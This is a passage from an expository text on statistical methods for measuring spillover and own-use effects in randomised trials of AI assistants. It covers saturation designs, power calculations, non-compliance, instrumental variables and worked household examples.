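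Suppose a language-learning assistant does not help with geography, housemates do not help each other with geography, and nobody has measured how studious each household is. Among people with the same access to the assistant at home, those whose housemates do 10 points better in geography score 5 points higher on the language test and 4 points higher in geography. The housemates' geography marks cannot cause either difference, so both must reflect studiousness. A difference in studiousness that adds 4 points in geography therefore adds 5 on the language test. Now suppose non-users who live with a user score 11 points higher on the language test and 4 points higher in geography than non-users who do not. Studiousness accounts for 5 of the 11 points, and spillover accounts for the other 6.

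With only the first control, the researcher would have seen the 4-point gap in geography and known that something was wrong, but would not have known how to convert the gap into points on the language test. The conversion assumes that geography marks reflect the same kind of studiousness that matters for languages. It is also hard to find a school subject that general-purpose assistants don't affect, because they can help with almost all of them. They don't affect height, but height doesn't show how hard a family studies.

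### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers without good negative controls can ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change their conclusion. VanderWeele and colleagues give a formula for spillover studies. Let one unit of the confounder in a person herself add λ points to her score, and let one unit in the other members of her cluster add τ points. If these effects simply add up, the bias is

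B = λ × (gap in her own confounder) + τ × (gap in the others' confounder),

where each gap is the difference between the two groups that the researcher is comparing. If a unit of studiousness adds 3 points to a person's own score and 2 to her housemate's, and buying households are one unit more studious, the bias is 3 + 2 = 5 and the corrected spillover is again 6. The researcher does not know these numbers, so she tries a range of them.

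Two similar estimates can differ in how well they hold up against unmeasured confounding. Hong and Raudenbush studied children who repeated a year of kindergarten, allowing for the possibility that a child's reading also depends on how many schoolmates repeat. Repeating the year appeared to lower reading scores by 8.18 points in schools where few children repeated and by 8.86 where many did. When they assumed that unmeasured confounders were as strong as the second-strongest measured ones, the estimated loss in schools with many repeaters fell to 4.25 points, with a confidence interval that still excluded zero. In schools with few repeaters it fell to 0.60, and the interval included zero.

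Sensitivity analysis is also possible when researchers do not know who lives or works with whom. Owusu and Avila Márquez assume limits on the size of the interference and on the dependence between people's treatments, and calculate the breakdown point at which a conclusion fails. Suppose half of a population uses an assistant and users outscore non-users by 8 points. If a housemate's access adds between 0 and 4 points on average, the direct effect lies between 4 and 12, however closely housemates' decisions are linked. If it could add as much as 16, the direct effect could be zero once the share of people whose housemate has access is 50 percentage points higher among users than among non-users. Ortyashov and Ghassami offer a similar analysis that also allows for unmeasured confounding and for differences between the people studied and the people the results are meant to apply to.

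### Bounds

In his 2006 lecture, Manski recommends starting from the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers, but fewer people have reason to believe those answers. He calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

The language-learner example shows how heavily the spillover estimate depends on assumptions. Twenty per cent of people are non-users who live with a user, and they average 61. Y(0, 1) is unobserved for the other 80% and could be anything between 0 and 100, so its population average lies between 0.2 × 61 = 12.2 and 12.2 + 80 = 92.2. By the same reasoning, using the 60% of people in households without the assistant, the average of Y(0, 0) lies between 30 and 70. The spillover is therefore between −57.8 and +62.2 points. Bounds of this kind always include zero, because without assumptions it is never possible to rule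 out from data that a treatment has no effect.

Two assumptions narrow the range to between 0 and 11 points. The first is that a housemate's access never lowers anyone's score, so the spillover is at least zero. The second is that households that bought access would have scored at least as well as the others without it, which makes the naive estimate of 11 points an upper limit. Someone who thinks an assistant can make a housemate lazy will reject the first assumption and have to accept negative values too.

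## Which experiments can separate own gains from spillover?

When a lottery decides who gets the assistant, keen households are no more likely than others to get it, so the head start that distorts observational comparisons disappears on average. Even with a fair lottery, researchers can still measure the wrong effect, as the four household experiments showed. To measure spillover, researchers have to compare non-users who live or work with users against non-users who don't. To measure a person's own gain, they have to compare users and non-users whose companions have the same access. Whether the data contain these groups depends on how the lottery assigns access.

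### Four kinds of lottery

The simplest lottery draws people one by one and ignores households and teams. This works well for pairs. If each person gets access with probability one half, a quarter of households have no user, half have one and a quarter have two, so all four averages from Y(0, 0) to Y(1, 1) appear in the data. The researchers who tossed a coin for each person and found an uplift of 8 could have estimated the own gain of 10 and the spillovers of 6 and 2 from the same scores if they had recorded who lived with whom. The lottery works less well for larger clusters. In a team of eight, a coin toss for each member leaves the whole team without access once in 256 times. Among 1,250 such teams, about five would have no users and about five would have only users, and any estimate of the full-rollout effect would have to come from those ten teams.

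Researchers often fix the number of users instead, for example at four in every team of eight. This holds saturation at one half, so they learn only the gap between users and non-users at that level. That gap can be close to zero even when the treatment works. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, give deworming as an example. People who take the medicine soon catch worms again from those who did not, so the two groups in a village look alike at every level of coverage, even though treating nearly everyone would help them all.

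Cluster randomisation gives access to everyone in some clusters and to no one in the others. It estimates the full-rollout effect, which is 12 in the household example, but cannot separate own gains from spillover. The same problem arises when firms buy the assistant for whole teams or not at all.

A third option is to give one member access in some clusters and nobody access in the others. The researchers then observe sole users (60), the housemates of sole users (56) and people in households without the assistant (50), which gives an own gain of 10 and a spillover of 6. Without the clusters that have no access, they could measure only the difference of 4 between sole users and their housemates. No household has two users in this design, so it leaves the full-rollout effect unknown.

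The most informative lottery has two stages. Researchers first randomly choose what share of each cluster will get licences, and then which members get them. Statisticians call this a randomised saturation design. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022) note in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* that it includes cluster randomisation and the fixed-share lottery as special cases. In two-person households, researchers randomly give each household zero, one or two licences, which lets them estimate all four averages.

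| Lottery | What it identifies (household example) | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of every cluster | Gap between users and non-users at that share (4) | Spillover; full rollout |
| Each person separately, clusters recorded | All effects in pairs; in large clusters, only effects near the average share | Full rollout in large clusters |
| Whole clusters or none | Full-rollout effect (12) | Own gain; spillover |
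| One member of some clusters, none in others | Sole user's gain (10); spillover from one user (6) | Effect of further users; full rollout |
| Several saturations, including 0 and 1 | All of these, at the saturations drawn | Saturations in between, without an assumption about the curve |

Researchers can miscalculate saturation if they recruit only some of the people who interact, because saturation is the treated share of the whole group. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of the sample, so the true saturation was 20%. Similarly, an AI trial that recruits half of each team and gives licences to half of its recruits has a saturation of 25%. A trial may also have no cluster without AI. Researchers can then still estimate how outcomes change between the lowest saturation in the trial and the higher ones, but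 not between zero and the lowest.

### Letters to parents in Philadelphia

In the 2014–15 school year, Todd Rogers and Avi Feller ran a trial in Philadelphia that sent parents five mailings about a child who often missed school, each giving the number of days the child had been absent. One lottery decided which households got mailings. Each mailing could cover only one child, so a second lottery picked the child in households with several eligible children. Basse and Feller (2016), in *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, reanalysed the 3,876 households with two or more eligible children (8,654 students), of which 2,568 had been assigned to get mailings and 1,308 to get none.

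Students in the control households missed about 13 days a year. The mailings cut absences by about 1.2 days for the child they were about and by about 0.7 days for siblings. In the control group, 36% of students missed 18 days or more. The mailings lowered that share by about 4 percentage points for the chosen children and about 3 points for siblings, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The spillover to siblings was 60 to 80% as large as the effect on the chosen child, depending on the measure.

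If the school district had sent mailings to every household, it could only have compared the chosen children with their siblings, and would have found a gain of about half a day. Ignoring the siblings' gains also makes the programme look more expensive. In a two-child household, one set of mailings adds 1.2 days of school for the chosen child but 1.9 days across both children. Counting both lowers Basse and Feller's estimate of the cost per extra day from around $5 to around $3.

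The analysis assumes that children in different households do not affect one another's attendance, and Basse and Feller acknowledge that this fails if friends skip school together. If the mailings also got some control children back to school, both estimates are too low. They also argue that a spillover about as large as the main effect makes a separate programme for families with several eligible children unnecessary. That is a reasonable guess about costs, but no family in the trial got mailings about two children, so the effect of a second set is unknown.

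### Job counselling in France

A trial in France tested for spillover that makes other people worse off. In 2007 the French labour ministry decided to test paying private agencies to give intensive counselling to graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, worried that the programme might only reshuffle a fixed number of jobs. They divided 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery set the share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with one area at each level. A second lottery chose who in each area would get the offer. Nearly 30,000 people took part, and about 35% of those offered counselling enrolled, so the results measure the effect of the offer.

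After eight months, people with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without it in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this gap, and the programme would have looked like a success. People without the offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme. People with the offer were therefore only about 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, reports in its summary of the trial that even the gap within areas had disappeared after twelve months. In the most competitive job markets, people without the offer were 7.7 points worse off than people in areas with no programme.

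The evidence for displacement is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and the loss for fixed-term contracts of more than six months was 1.3 points and not significant. If counselling moves jobs from one graduate to another, people without the offer should do worse where more of their rivals have it, but Crépon and colleagues could not reject that the loss was the same at every saturation above zero. They suggest the trial may have lacked the power to detect a difference. They also had no data on job seekers who were ineligible for the programme, some of whom may have lost out to counselled graduates. Losses among eligible graduates were larger where they competed mainly with one another, which fits that possibility.

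An assistant that writes job applications could produce the same pattern, and a trial that drew individual applicants within one city would miss it.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial of 235 labour markets sounds enormous, and it was still too small to trace how displacement changed with the treated share. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose the language test has a standard deviation of 15 points and researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level) if the effect is real. When all observations are independent, each of the two groups being compared needs

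n = 2 × 15² × 2.8² / δ² = 3,528 / δ²

people, where δ is the size of the effect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors an estimate needs to count as significant, and 0.84, the extra distance that makes this happen 80% of the time.

| Effect | Size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 12 points | 25 |
| Spillover on non-users | 6 points | 98 |
| Spillover on users | 2 points | 882 |

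Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Showing that two effects differ takes even more. If spillover is 4 points larger for non-users than for users, researchers need 441 people in each of four groups, or 1,764 in total, to detect the difference.

People in the same cluster are not independent observations, because they share a teacher, a manager or a home. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two members of the same cluster, the average of n members has variance

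(1/n²) × [n × 15² + n(n − 1) × ρ × 15²] = (15²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The factor in the last bracket is the design effect. A trial that randomises whole clusters needs the table's sample size multiplied by this factor. Basse and Feller cite 0.1 to 0.3 as typical values of ρ in the social sciences. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.2 for pairs, 2.4 for teams of eight and 6.8 for classes of 30. Detecting the full-rollout effect of 12 points by randomising whole classes then takes about 167 pupils, or six classes, per group. In practice it takes a few more classes, because standard errors are unreliable with so few clusters. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 200 classes per group.

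Baird and colleagues extend this calculation to saturation designs. Let N be the total number of people, f the share of clusters at a given saturation, c the share of clusters with no users, and s the share of members who belong to the group of interest (the users, or the non-users) at that saturation. The squared standard error of that group's difference from the untouched clusters is

(15²/N) × [nρ(1/f + 1/c) + (1 − ρ)(1/(sf) + 1/c)].

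The first term depends on the number of clusters and the second on the number of people. For 120 teams of eight with ρ = 0.2, the formula gives the following smallest effects that a trial can detect with 80% power.

| Saturations, with equal numbers of teams | Full-rollout effect | Spillover on non-users when half the team has access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4.2 points | not identified |
| 0 and 1/2 | not identified | 4.5 points |
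| 0, 1/2 and 1 | 5.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 | 6.6 points | 7.2 points |

With three saturations, the trial would probably detect a spillover of 6 points. With five saturations and the same 960 people, it would be more likely to miss that spillover than the planners intended. Baird and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. Varying saturation lets researchers see how effects change with coverage, but it reduces the precision of the simple comparison between treated people and clusters where no one is treated. Researchers can recover some precision by pooling all the teams and assuming that spillover rises linearly with saturation, but a skill that spreads only once half the team has it would violate that assumption. Cai and colleagues show that without interference, the best design for a simple difference in averages is one of the two extremes, either assigning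 whole clusters to treatment or control or treating the same share of every cluster.

Baird and colleagues also work out how to divide the clusters. Every effect is a comparison with the untouched clusters, so adding an untouched cluster makes every estimate more precise, while adding a cluster at another saturation improves only the estimates at that saturation. Researchers who mainly want the slope, meaning the change in outcomes as coverage rises, do best with two saturations that are equally far from 50% and at least 70 percentage points apart. For teams of eight with ρ = 0.2, the best pair is about 14% and 86%, or one and seven users per team. Testing whether the relationship is a straight line requires a third saturation.

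### Regression estimators

Most economists analyse such trials with a regression. For the trial with one licence in some households and none in others, it is

score = β₀ + β₁ × (user) + β₂ × (non-user living with a user) + error,

and in the language example β₀ is 50, β₁ is 10 and β₂ is 6. Basse and Feller prove that when all clusters are the same size, these estimates equal the simple differences between group averages. The standard errors also match those that follow from the lottery itself, provided that the researcher clusters them, which means allowing for correlation within households. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals with clustered standard errors contained the true spillover 98% of the time. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained it only 86 or 87% of the time.

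Clusters of different sizes cause a subtler error. Suppose half of all households have two members and half have four, and being the only user adds 10 points in a household of two but 4 points in a household of four. With one licence per household, half of the users live in pairs, so the simple average of their gains is 7. But two-thirds of people live in the larger households, so the average gain per person is (2 × 10 + 4 × 4)/6 = 6. Basse and Feller recommend calculating the effects separately for each household size and weighting them by the number of people. They also suggest reporting an average that counts every household equally, since a school district and a family counsellor may care about different averages.

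A common regression for larger clusters includes the share of a person's colleagues who have access, which assumes that spillover is proportional to that share. Fang and Forastiere (2025), in *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects*, avoid this assumption by weighting observations according to the probabilities in the lottery. They set up the regression in three ways: around the person whose outcome changes, around the person whose access causes the change, and around pairs of people. All three give the same answer for average spillover, but the choice matters when researchers want to know whose access helps others most.

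In the parent-and-child households, the size of the spillover depends on whether it comes from the parent or the child. If each person gets access by a coin toss, children average 61.5 when the parent has the assistant and 55 when the parent does not, a spillover of 6.5 points. Parents average 56.5 when the child has it and 55 otherwise, a spillover of 1.5. A regression of each person's score on the housemate's access that ignores who is the parent gives the average of the two, 4 points. Fang and Forastiere let the spillover depend on the sender's characteristics, which requires a model of that dependence. They apply their estimators to a study of rice farmers in China whose neighbours had attended information sessions on weather insurance.

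### Testing whether there is any spillover

Researchers who want to know only whether spillover exists can test for it in a small trial with a randomisation test, which makes no assumptions about how scores are distributed. Suppose a trial tests one non-user in each of eight households, and in four households, drawn by lot, the other member has the assistant. If a housemate's access makes no difference, every non-user would have got the same score whichever four households were drawn. The researchers can therefore calculate the gap between the two groups for each of the 70 ways to pick four households from eight. If the non-users who live with users have the four highest scores, only one of the 70 draws produces a gap that large, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

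The hypothesis of no spillover doesn't specify how much people gain from their own access, so researchers can't work out what a user would have scored without it. They therefore pick a set of focal people and use only redrawn lotteries that leave those people's own access unchanged. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) improves on an earlier way of picking them. If researchers choose the focal children in Philadelphia before looking at the lottery, then in two-child households that got mailings, half of the focal children will be the ones the mailings were about, who can't be used to test for spillover. Choosing from among the siblings after the lottery lets researchers use every focal child, as long as the test accounts for how the children were chosen. With this method the paper confirmed a substantial spillover in the Philadelphia data,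 nearly as large as the effect on the children the mailings were about.

The researcher can use any measure of the gap, including one from machine learning. Guo, Lee and Toulis (2025), in *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments*, fit one model that predicts outcomes with the treatment and one that predicts them without it, and compare the prediction errors. They repeat the comparison under redrawn lotteries. The false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size, even if the models are poor. They also develop versions of the test for spillover. Their basic test can show that the treatment has an effect, but not how large the effect is or whether it leaves people better or worse off.

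A non-significant result from any of these tests does not show that spillover is absent. Suppose the true spillover on users is 2 points and a trial has 98 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 6 points. The trial would have about a 15% chance of a significant result. Even if its estimate were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −4.2 to +4.2 points. The average spillover can also be zero when spillover helps some people and harms others.

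Researchers who want to argue that spillover is negligible should use an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest spillover they would ignore, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Ruling out spillovers beyond 2 points in either direction, with 80% power when the true spillover is zero, takes about 960 people per group.

### Choosing the unit in AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a "confounded randomization unit" among the threats to AI trials. Its example is a trial that randomises individuals although they work in teams whose members talk to one another. An analysis of individuals then overstates its precision. The paper recommends randomising the group within which people affect one another, and reporting the within-cluster correlation so that others can plan their samples.

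They also recommend using a stricter significance threshold, 0.005, for new claims about AI and planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available. On the language test, those effects equal 4.5 to 6 points. At the stricter threshold, detecting a spillover of 6 points requires about 167 people per group instead of 98, and detecting a spillover of 2 points requires about 1,500 instead of 882.

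Existing trials are far smaller. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had 110 participants. If these were independent people split into two equal groups, the smallest detectable effect at the usual 5% level would be 8 points, so the trial could detect the sole user's gain of 10 but not the spillover of 6. Randomising whole teams of eight, as advised, would leave about 14 teams, and with ρ = 0.2 the smallest detectable effect would rise to about 12.4 points. This is the right design for measuring the full-rollout effect, but the sample would be too small to be confident of finding it. The only real remedy is to recruit more teams, although testing the same people before the trial can help by explaining part of the variation in their later scores.

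### Phased rollouts

Companies often release a product in stages, and if a lottery decides the order, the stages form an experiment. Suppose a firm with 90 teams gives the assistant to 30 teams in January, 30 in March and 30 in May. From January to March it can compare 30 teams that have the assistant with 60 that are waiting, and from March to May it can compare 60 with 30. Each comparison is between teams on the same date, so a busy season affects both sides. Because whole teams switch at once, this stepped-wedge design measures the full-rollout effect. To measure spillover too, the firm can use a second lottery to pick half of the January teams and give them licences for only half of their members until March. Some employees would get the assistant later, and the estimate of the full-rollout effect would be less precise until March, because it would rest on 15 fully equipped teams instead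 of 30.

Software companies more commonly stage a release by account, for example to a random 5% of accounts and later to a random 50%. This gives a fair comparison of users with non-users at each stage, but saturation rises for everyone at once. In the household example, non-users would average 50.3 points when 5% of people have the assistant and 53 when half do. If people also improve by 3 points through practice between the stages, the non-users' average rises by 5.7 points, and the company cannot tell how much of that comes from spillover and how much from practice. It could separate the two effects by raising the share of people with the assistant faster in some randomly chosen towns than in others.

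A phased rollout gives a fair comparison only if the order in which teams get the assistant is random. If managers put the most enthusiastic teams first, the comparison with waiting teams suffers from selection bias, as an observational study can. Employees who know that the assistant arrives in March might also put off tedious work until then, which would make the January teams look relatively more productive. The assistant may change during the rollout, so that the May teams start with a newer model than the January teams did. Once the last teams have the assistant, no comparison group remains, so the firm can't use the rollout to measure an effect that takes a year to develop.

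Companies also create variation by accident, when a launch reaches some places before others. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, discuss natural experiments like this, such as the random assignment of students to classrooms or refugees to cities. Researchers who use them have to find variation large enough to matter and be sure that it changed only a few things, in predictable ways. They also need many roughly independent groups. If an assistant launches in one country but not in its neighbour, and people within each country influence one another freely, the researchers have only two groups, even if millions of people live in each.

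## What if people skip the assistant they are given or borrow one they are not?

A lottery can decide who gets a licence for an AI assistant, but not who uses it. Some licence holders never log in, and some people without a licence use a relative's. Statisticians call both non-compliance. About 35% of the job seekers in the French counselling trial took up the offer. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial (covered in a later section), not everyone with a licence used it. From here on, z and g in Y(z, g) refer to use of the assistant, whether or not the user holds a licence.

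### The usual correction

Suppose everyone in a trial lives alone, so that nobody affects anybody else. Half of the licence holders use the assistant, and it adds 10 points to their scores. They are also the keener half, who would score 55 without it, while the others would score 45. The users therefore score 65, the holders who ignore the assistant score 45, and people without a licence average 50. Comparing users with the holders who ignore it gives a difference of 20 points, but half of that difference exists because the users are keener.

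The intention-to-treat effect avoids this by comparing everyone who got a licence with everyone who did not, whatever they went on to do. Here it is 55 − 50 = 5 points, the effect of handing out licences. To get from there to the effect of using the assistant, researchers divide by the difference in use between the two groups:

Wald ratio = (difference in average outcome) / (difference in share of users) = 5 / 0.5 = 10.

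If a licence does nothing for people who ignore it, the whole 5-point average gain must come from the half who used it. The lottery is an instrumental variable, which means that it randomly changes who uses the assistant and affects the outcome only through that use. The second condition is called the exclusion restriction. The ratio also requires monotonicity, which means that nobody would use the assistant only if refused a licence. Under these conditions, it gives the average gain among compliers, the people who use the assistant if they get a licence and not otherwise. It doesn't measure the gain for people who would never use the assistant.

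### What interference does to the ratio

In the two-person households described earlier, the score is 50 when nobody uses the assistant, 60 for a sole user, 56 for a sole user's partner, and 62 for each person when both use it. Half of the licence holders use the assistant, nobody else does, the users are no keener than anyone else, and partners decide independently whether to use it.

If the lottery tosses a coin for each person, a quarter of partners are users. Licence holders average 56 and the others 51.5, so the intention-to-treat effect is 4.5 points. Dividing it by the half of licence holders who use the assistant gives 9. This is the causal effect of a person's own use when a quarter of partners use the assistant (10 − 4 × 0.25), and it doesn't include what the partners gained. In the French trial, the same division turns the 2.5-point gap within areas into about 7 percentage points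 per graduate who enrolled, although most of that gap seems to have come from losses among people without the offer.

If the lottery draws whole households, the ratio is too large. In a household with two licences, each combination of users is equally likely, so the average score is (62 + 60 + 56 + 50) / 4 = 57. Households without licences average 50, so the intention-to-treat effect is 7 points. Half of licence holders use the assistant, so the ratio is 7 / 0.5 = 14, which is more than the 12 points that a full rollout would bring even if everyone used the assistant.

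The exclusion restriction fails because a licence now always comes with one for the partner, so it can raise a person's score even if she never logs in. The non-users in these households gain 3 points on average from their partners. The ratio counts those points as part of the users' gain, which is 11 on average without them.

| Who gets a licence | Holders' average | Others' average | Intention-to-treat effect | Ratio | What the ratio measures |
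|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, with probability one half | 56 | 51.5 | 4.5 | 9 | Own gain when a quarter of partners use it |
| Both members or neither | 57 | 50 | 7 | 14 | Points gained by the whole household per user |
| Exactly one member of every household | 55 | 53 | 2 | 4 | Sole user's gain minus the partner's |
| One recruited member; the other never | 55 | 50 | 5 | 10 | Sole user's gain |

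The ratio of 14 also depends on how partners' choices to use the assistant are related, which the lottery does not control. If in every pair both partners use it or neither does, the ratio falls to 12. If exactly one partner in every pair uses it, the ratio rises to 16.

Randomising whole clusters is the standard advice for avoiding interference, and it works for the intention-to-treat effect. A school that plans to offer licences to every family and expects half of the people to use them can rely on the intention-to-treat estimate of 7. But inferring the effect of use from the effect of the offer fails when people in a cluster affect one another. Kang and Keele (2018), in *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance*, point out that earlier work on non-compliance in such trials mostly treated spillover as a nuisance or assumed there was none.

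Without interference, the intention-to-treat effect has the same sign as the effect of use but is smaller, and a simple division converts one into the other. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Vazquez-Bare, 2020) shows that none of this holds under interference. The intention-to-treat effect can even be zero when every underlying effect is positive. In the parent-and-child households, a child scores 60 when only the child uses the assistant and also 60 when only the parent does. A trial that gives one licence to every household would show no difference between children with a licence and children without one, at any rate of use.

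### Borrowed accounts

Now suppose one member of every household gets a licence and always uses it, and half of the partners borrow the account. In those households both members score 62. In the other households the holder scores 60 and the partner 56. Holders average 61 and partners 59, so the contrast falls from 4 points to 2.

Dividing by the difference in use, 1 − 0.5, brings the contrast back to 4. This removes the contamination, but 4 is not the uplift because it leaves out what the partners gain. No adjustment for use can recover that gain when every household has a licence. Adding households without licences helps only partly. The partners average 9 points more than people in those households, but that average combines the 6 points gained by partners who only live with a user and the 12 gained by those who also borrow the account.

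Dropping households where a partner borrowed the assistant reintroduces the selection that the lottery was meant to prevent, because borrowers are seldom typical. If the partners who borrowed would have scored 54 in a household without the assistant and the other partners 46, dropping the borrowing households leaves holders at 60 and partners at 46 + 6 = 52. The contrast is then 8, twice what it would have been if nobody had borrowed. The number of people who borrowed is still useful for the ratio.

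Borrowing from a partner also differs from using a free chatbot, because it happens only if the partner has a licence. Vazquez-Bare shows how to check for this in a trial of pairs. Researchers look at people without a licence and compare the rate of use between those whose partner has one and those whose partner does not. Any difference means that licences spread use to partners as well as benefits. The check needs only a record of who used the assistant, so researchers can run it before anyone has marked a test.

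### Recovering the separate effects

The statistician Michael Sobel showed in 2006 that the Wald ratio generally fails under interference, but he did not solve the problem. It is difficult because people can respond in so many ways. With two people, licences can be allocated in four ways, and each person may or may not use the assistant under each allocation, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of person. Every solution since then rules out some of these types.

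*Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (Kang and Imbens, 2016) addresses this through the design of the trial. It uses a two-stage lottery to assign encouragement instead of treatment, for example with a 20% chance in some clusters and an 80% chance in the others. Encouragement can be a licence or just a prompt to use something already available. It has to be private, so that it changes only the behaviour of the person who gets it. The paper cites a study of financial aid in rural China, in which students heard about the money in a private talk with the principal and received a notice urging them not to discuss it.

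If that holds, the ratio within each group of clusters gives compliers' gain from their own use at that level of encouragement. In the households, 10% of partners are users at the lower level and 40% at the higher one, and the ratios are 9.6 and 8.4. Estimating spillover requires a further assumption, one-sided non-compliance, which means that people without encouragement cannot get the assistant. Everyone without encouragement is then a non-user, so researchers can compare them across the two groups. The difference, 52.4 − 50.6 = 1.8 points, is the effect on a non-user of raising partners' use from 10% to 40%. If some people without encouragement get the assistant anyway, researchers can estimate only the difference between the spillover on users and the spillover on non-users.

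For pairs, Vazquez-Bare needs only a simpler trial, in which some households get one licence and the others get none. Again, people without a licence must have no access to the assistant. Dividing the gains from a licence by the rate of use gives 5 / 0.5 = 10 for the holder and 3 / 0.5 = 6 for the holder's partner, which match the true values.

Before a 2012 election in Birmingham, Florian Foos and Eline de Rooij had callers telephone one randomly chosen member of some two-voter households and encourage that person to vote. About 45% of the people on the call list took the call. The ordinary ratio put the effect of taking the call on turnout at 4 percentage points. Vazquez-Bare's reanalysis with this method estimates an increase of about 7 points for the person who took the call and 10 points for the partner. The ordinary ratio was too low because those partners made up roughly 28% of its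 comparison group (6.75 − 0.28 × 10.17 ≈ 3.9).

The estimates of 7 points for the person who answered and 10 for the partner don't show that a call did more for the partner. Their 95% intervals, roughly 2 to 12 points and 5 to 15, overlap heavily. The estimates also cover different people, since the 7 is for people who answer such calls and the 10 is for everyone who lives with someone who does, including people who would have hung up themselves.

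Larger groups require more assumptions, because when several members of a team have licences, nobody can tell whether a user would have used the assistant on her own or only because colleagues were using it too. DiTraglia, García-Jimeno and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying causal effects in experiments with spillovers and non-compliance*, study experiments that randomise the share of each group offered the treatment. They assume that people without an offer cannot get the treatment and that nobody's take-up depends on colleagues' offers. Randomising the share offered then creates random variation in how many colleagues are users, which matters because teams with many users may be keener. Their model lets effects differ between people and lets those who expect to gain more be likelier to accept, but it assumes that an outcome depends on colleagues only through the share who are users. A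 team leader whose use matters eight times as much as anyone else's would violate that assumption.

### When uptake depends on other people

For AI assistants, the assumption that one person's take-up doesn't depend on other people looks like the weakest of these, because people show each other what a tool can do. The best evidence in hand comes from a job-training scheme in Rwanda, not from AI assistants. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (2020) estimates that participation in the scheme would rise by 27 percentage points as the treated share of a participant's village neighbours went from none to all. The planners had worried that neighbours' cash grants would instead put people off the training. The study found no spillover on outcomes, so a trial can have spillovers on take-up without having them on outcomes.

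Imai, Jiang and Malani (2021), in *Causal Inference with Interference and Noncompliance in Two-Stage Randomized Experiments*, allow that an offer to one person may change whether others take up the treatment, and that their taking it up may change her outcome. Their method estimates average direct and spillover effects for compliers. They applied it to their trial of India's national health insurance programme and found some evidence of spillover. Estimating the spillover effect requires stratified interference, the assumption that only the number of other people offered the treatment matters.

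Nibbering and Oosterveen (2025), in *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference*, object that this generality has a drawback, because the effects in Imai and colleagues' approach are weighted averages that mix the results of a person's own treatment with those of her peers' treatment. They also note that Kang and Imbens hold fixed how many peers get an offer, whereas a policymaker would rather know the effect when a given number of peers accept. They define that effect without the mixing, but estimate a range for it rather than a single value.

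Here is how the range arises. Imagine a trial in which some people become sole users when they get a licence, while an equal number live with a partner who starts using the assistant as soon as they do. Both kinds would average 50 without it. The sole users average 60. What the second kind would score as sole users is something nobody can observe, since they never are. Nibbering and Oosterveen fill the gap with other groups:

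- From below, with people in households where nobody uses the assistant even when both members have a licence. Say they average 48.
- From above, with sole users who would have the assistant with or without a licence. Say they average 65.

The average score as a sole user is then between (60 + 48) / 2 = 54 and (60 + 65) / 2 = 62.5. The direct effect is therefore between 4 and 12.5 points, a range that includes the true effect of 10.

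The lower limit assumes that using the assistant does not reduce people's scores on average, and that people who take it up would score at least as well without it as people who never take it up. The first assumption may not hold for a test of unaided skill, because someone who lets the assistant do the exercises may learn less. Another condition is that a licence can change whether the partner uses the assistant only if it changes whether the holder does. This fails if, for example, a father never uses his licence himself but his daughter logs in with his password.

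*Interacting Treatments With Endogenous Takeup* (Kormos, Lieli and Huber, 2025) studies a related quantity, how much one treatment changes the effect of another. In the households this is −4 points, because a person's own use adds 10 points if their partner doesn't use the assistant and 6 if the partner does. According to Nibbering and Oosterveen, that approach obtains bounds by assuming that other people's treatment never makes anyone worse off. That assumption is reasonable for housemates learning a language but wrong for two people applying for the same job.

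### What people who run uplift trials do about it

All these corrections require knowing who used the assistant. In interviews that Paskov and colleagues held in July and August 2025, researchers who run uplift trials described how they try to find this out and prevent unwanted use. Of the 53 people approached, 16 agreed to be interviewed, and only one of them worked at an AI company. The interviews show what this group worries about, but they don't measure how often control participants cheat or how well any remedy works.

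The interviewees saw spillover mainly in close groups such as classrooms, laboratories and training programmes, where people routinely share strategies. On contamination, one interviewee expected cheating to be "much more salient" than in other trials, especially when the control group has internet access. Paying participants for good performance mimics the motives people have in real work, but it can also make cheating worse by giving the control group a reason to use a chatbot.

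Their remedies do different things to the estimate, and the household example shows how.

**Restricted devices.** Some teams hand out locked-down Chromebooks or block AI sites on the network. This prevents contamination, where control participants use the assistant themselves, at least on that device, but it doesn't prevent spillover, such as a partner reading out an answer.

**Separated groups.** Other trials schedule the two groups at different times or recruit people who are unlikely to know each other. This removes both borrowing between the groups and the effects they have on each other, so the trial measures a sole user's gain instead of the effect of a full rollout.

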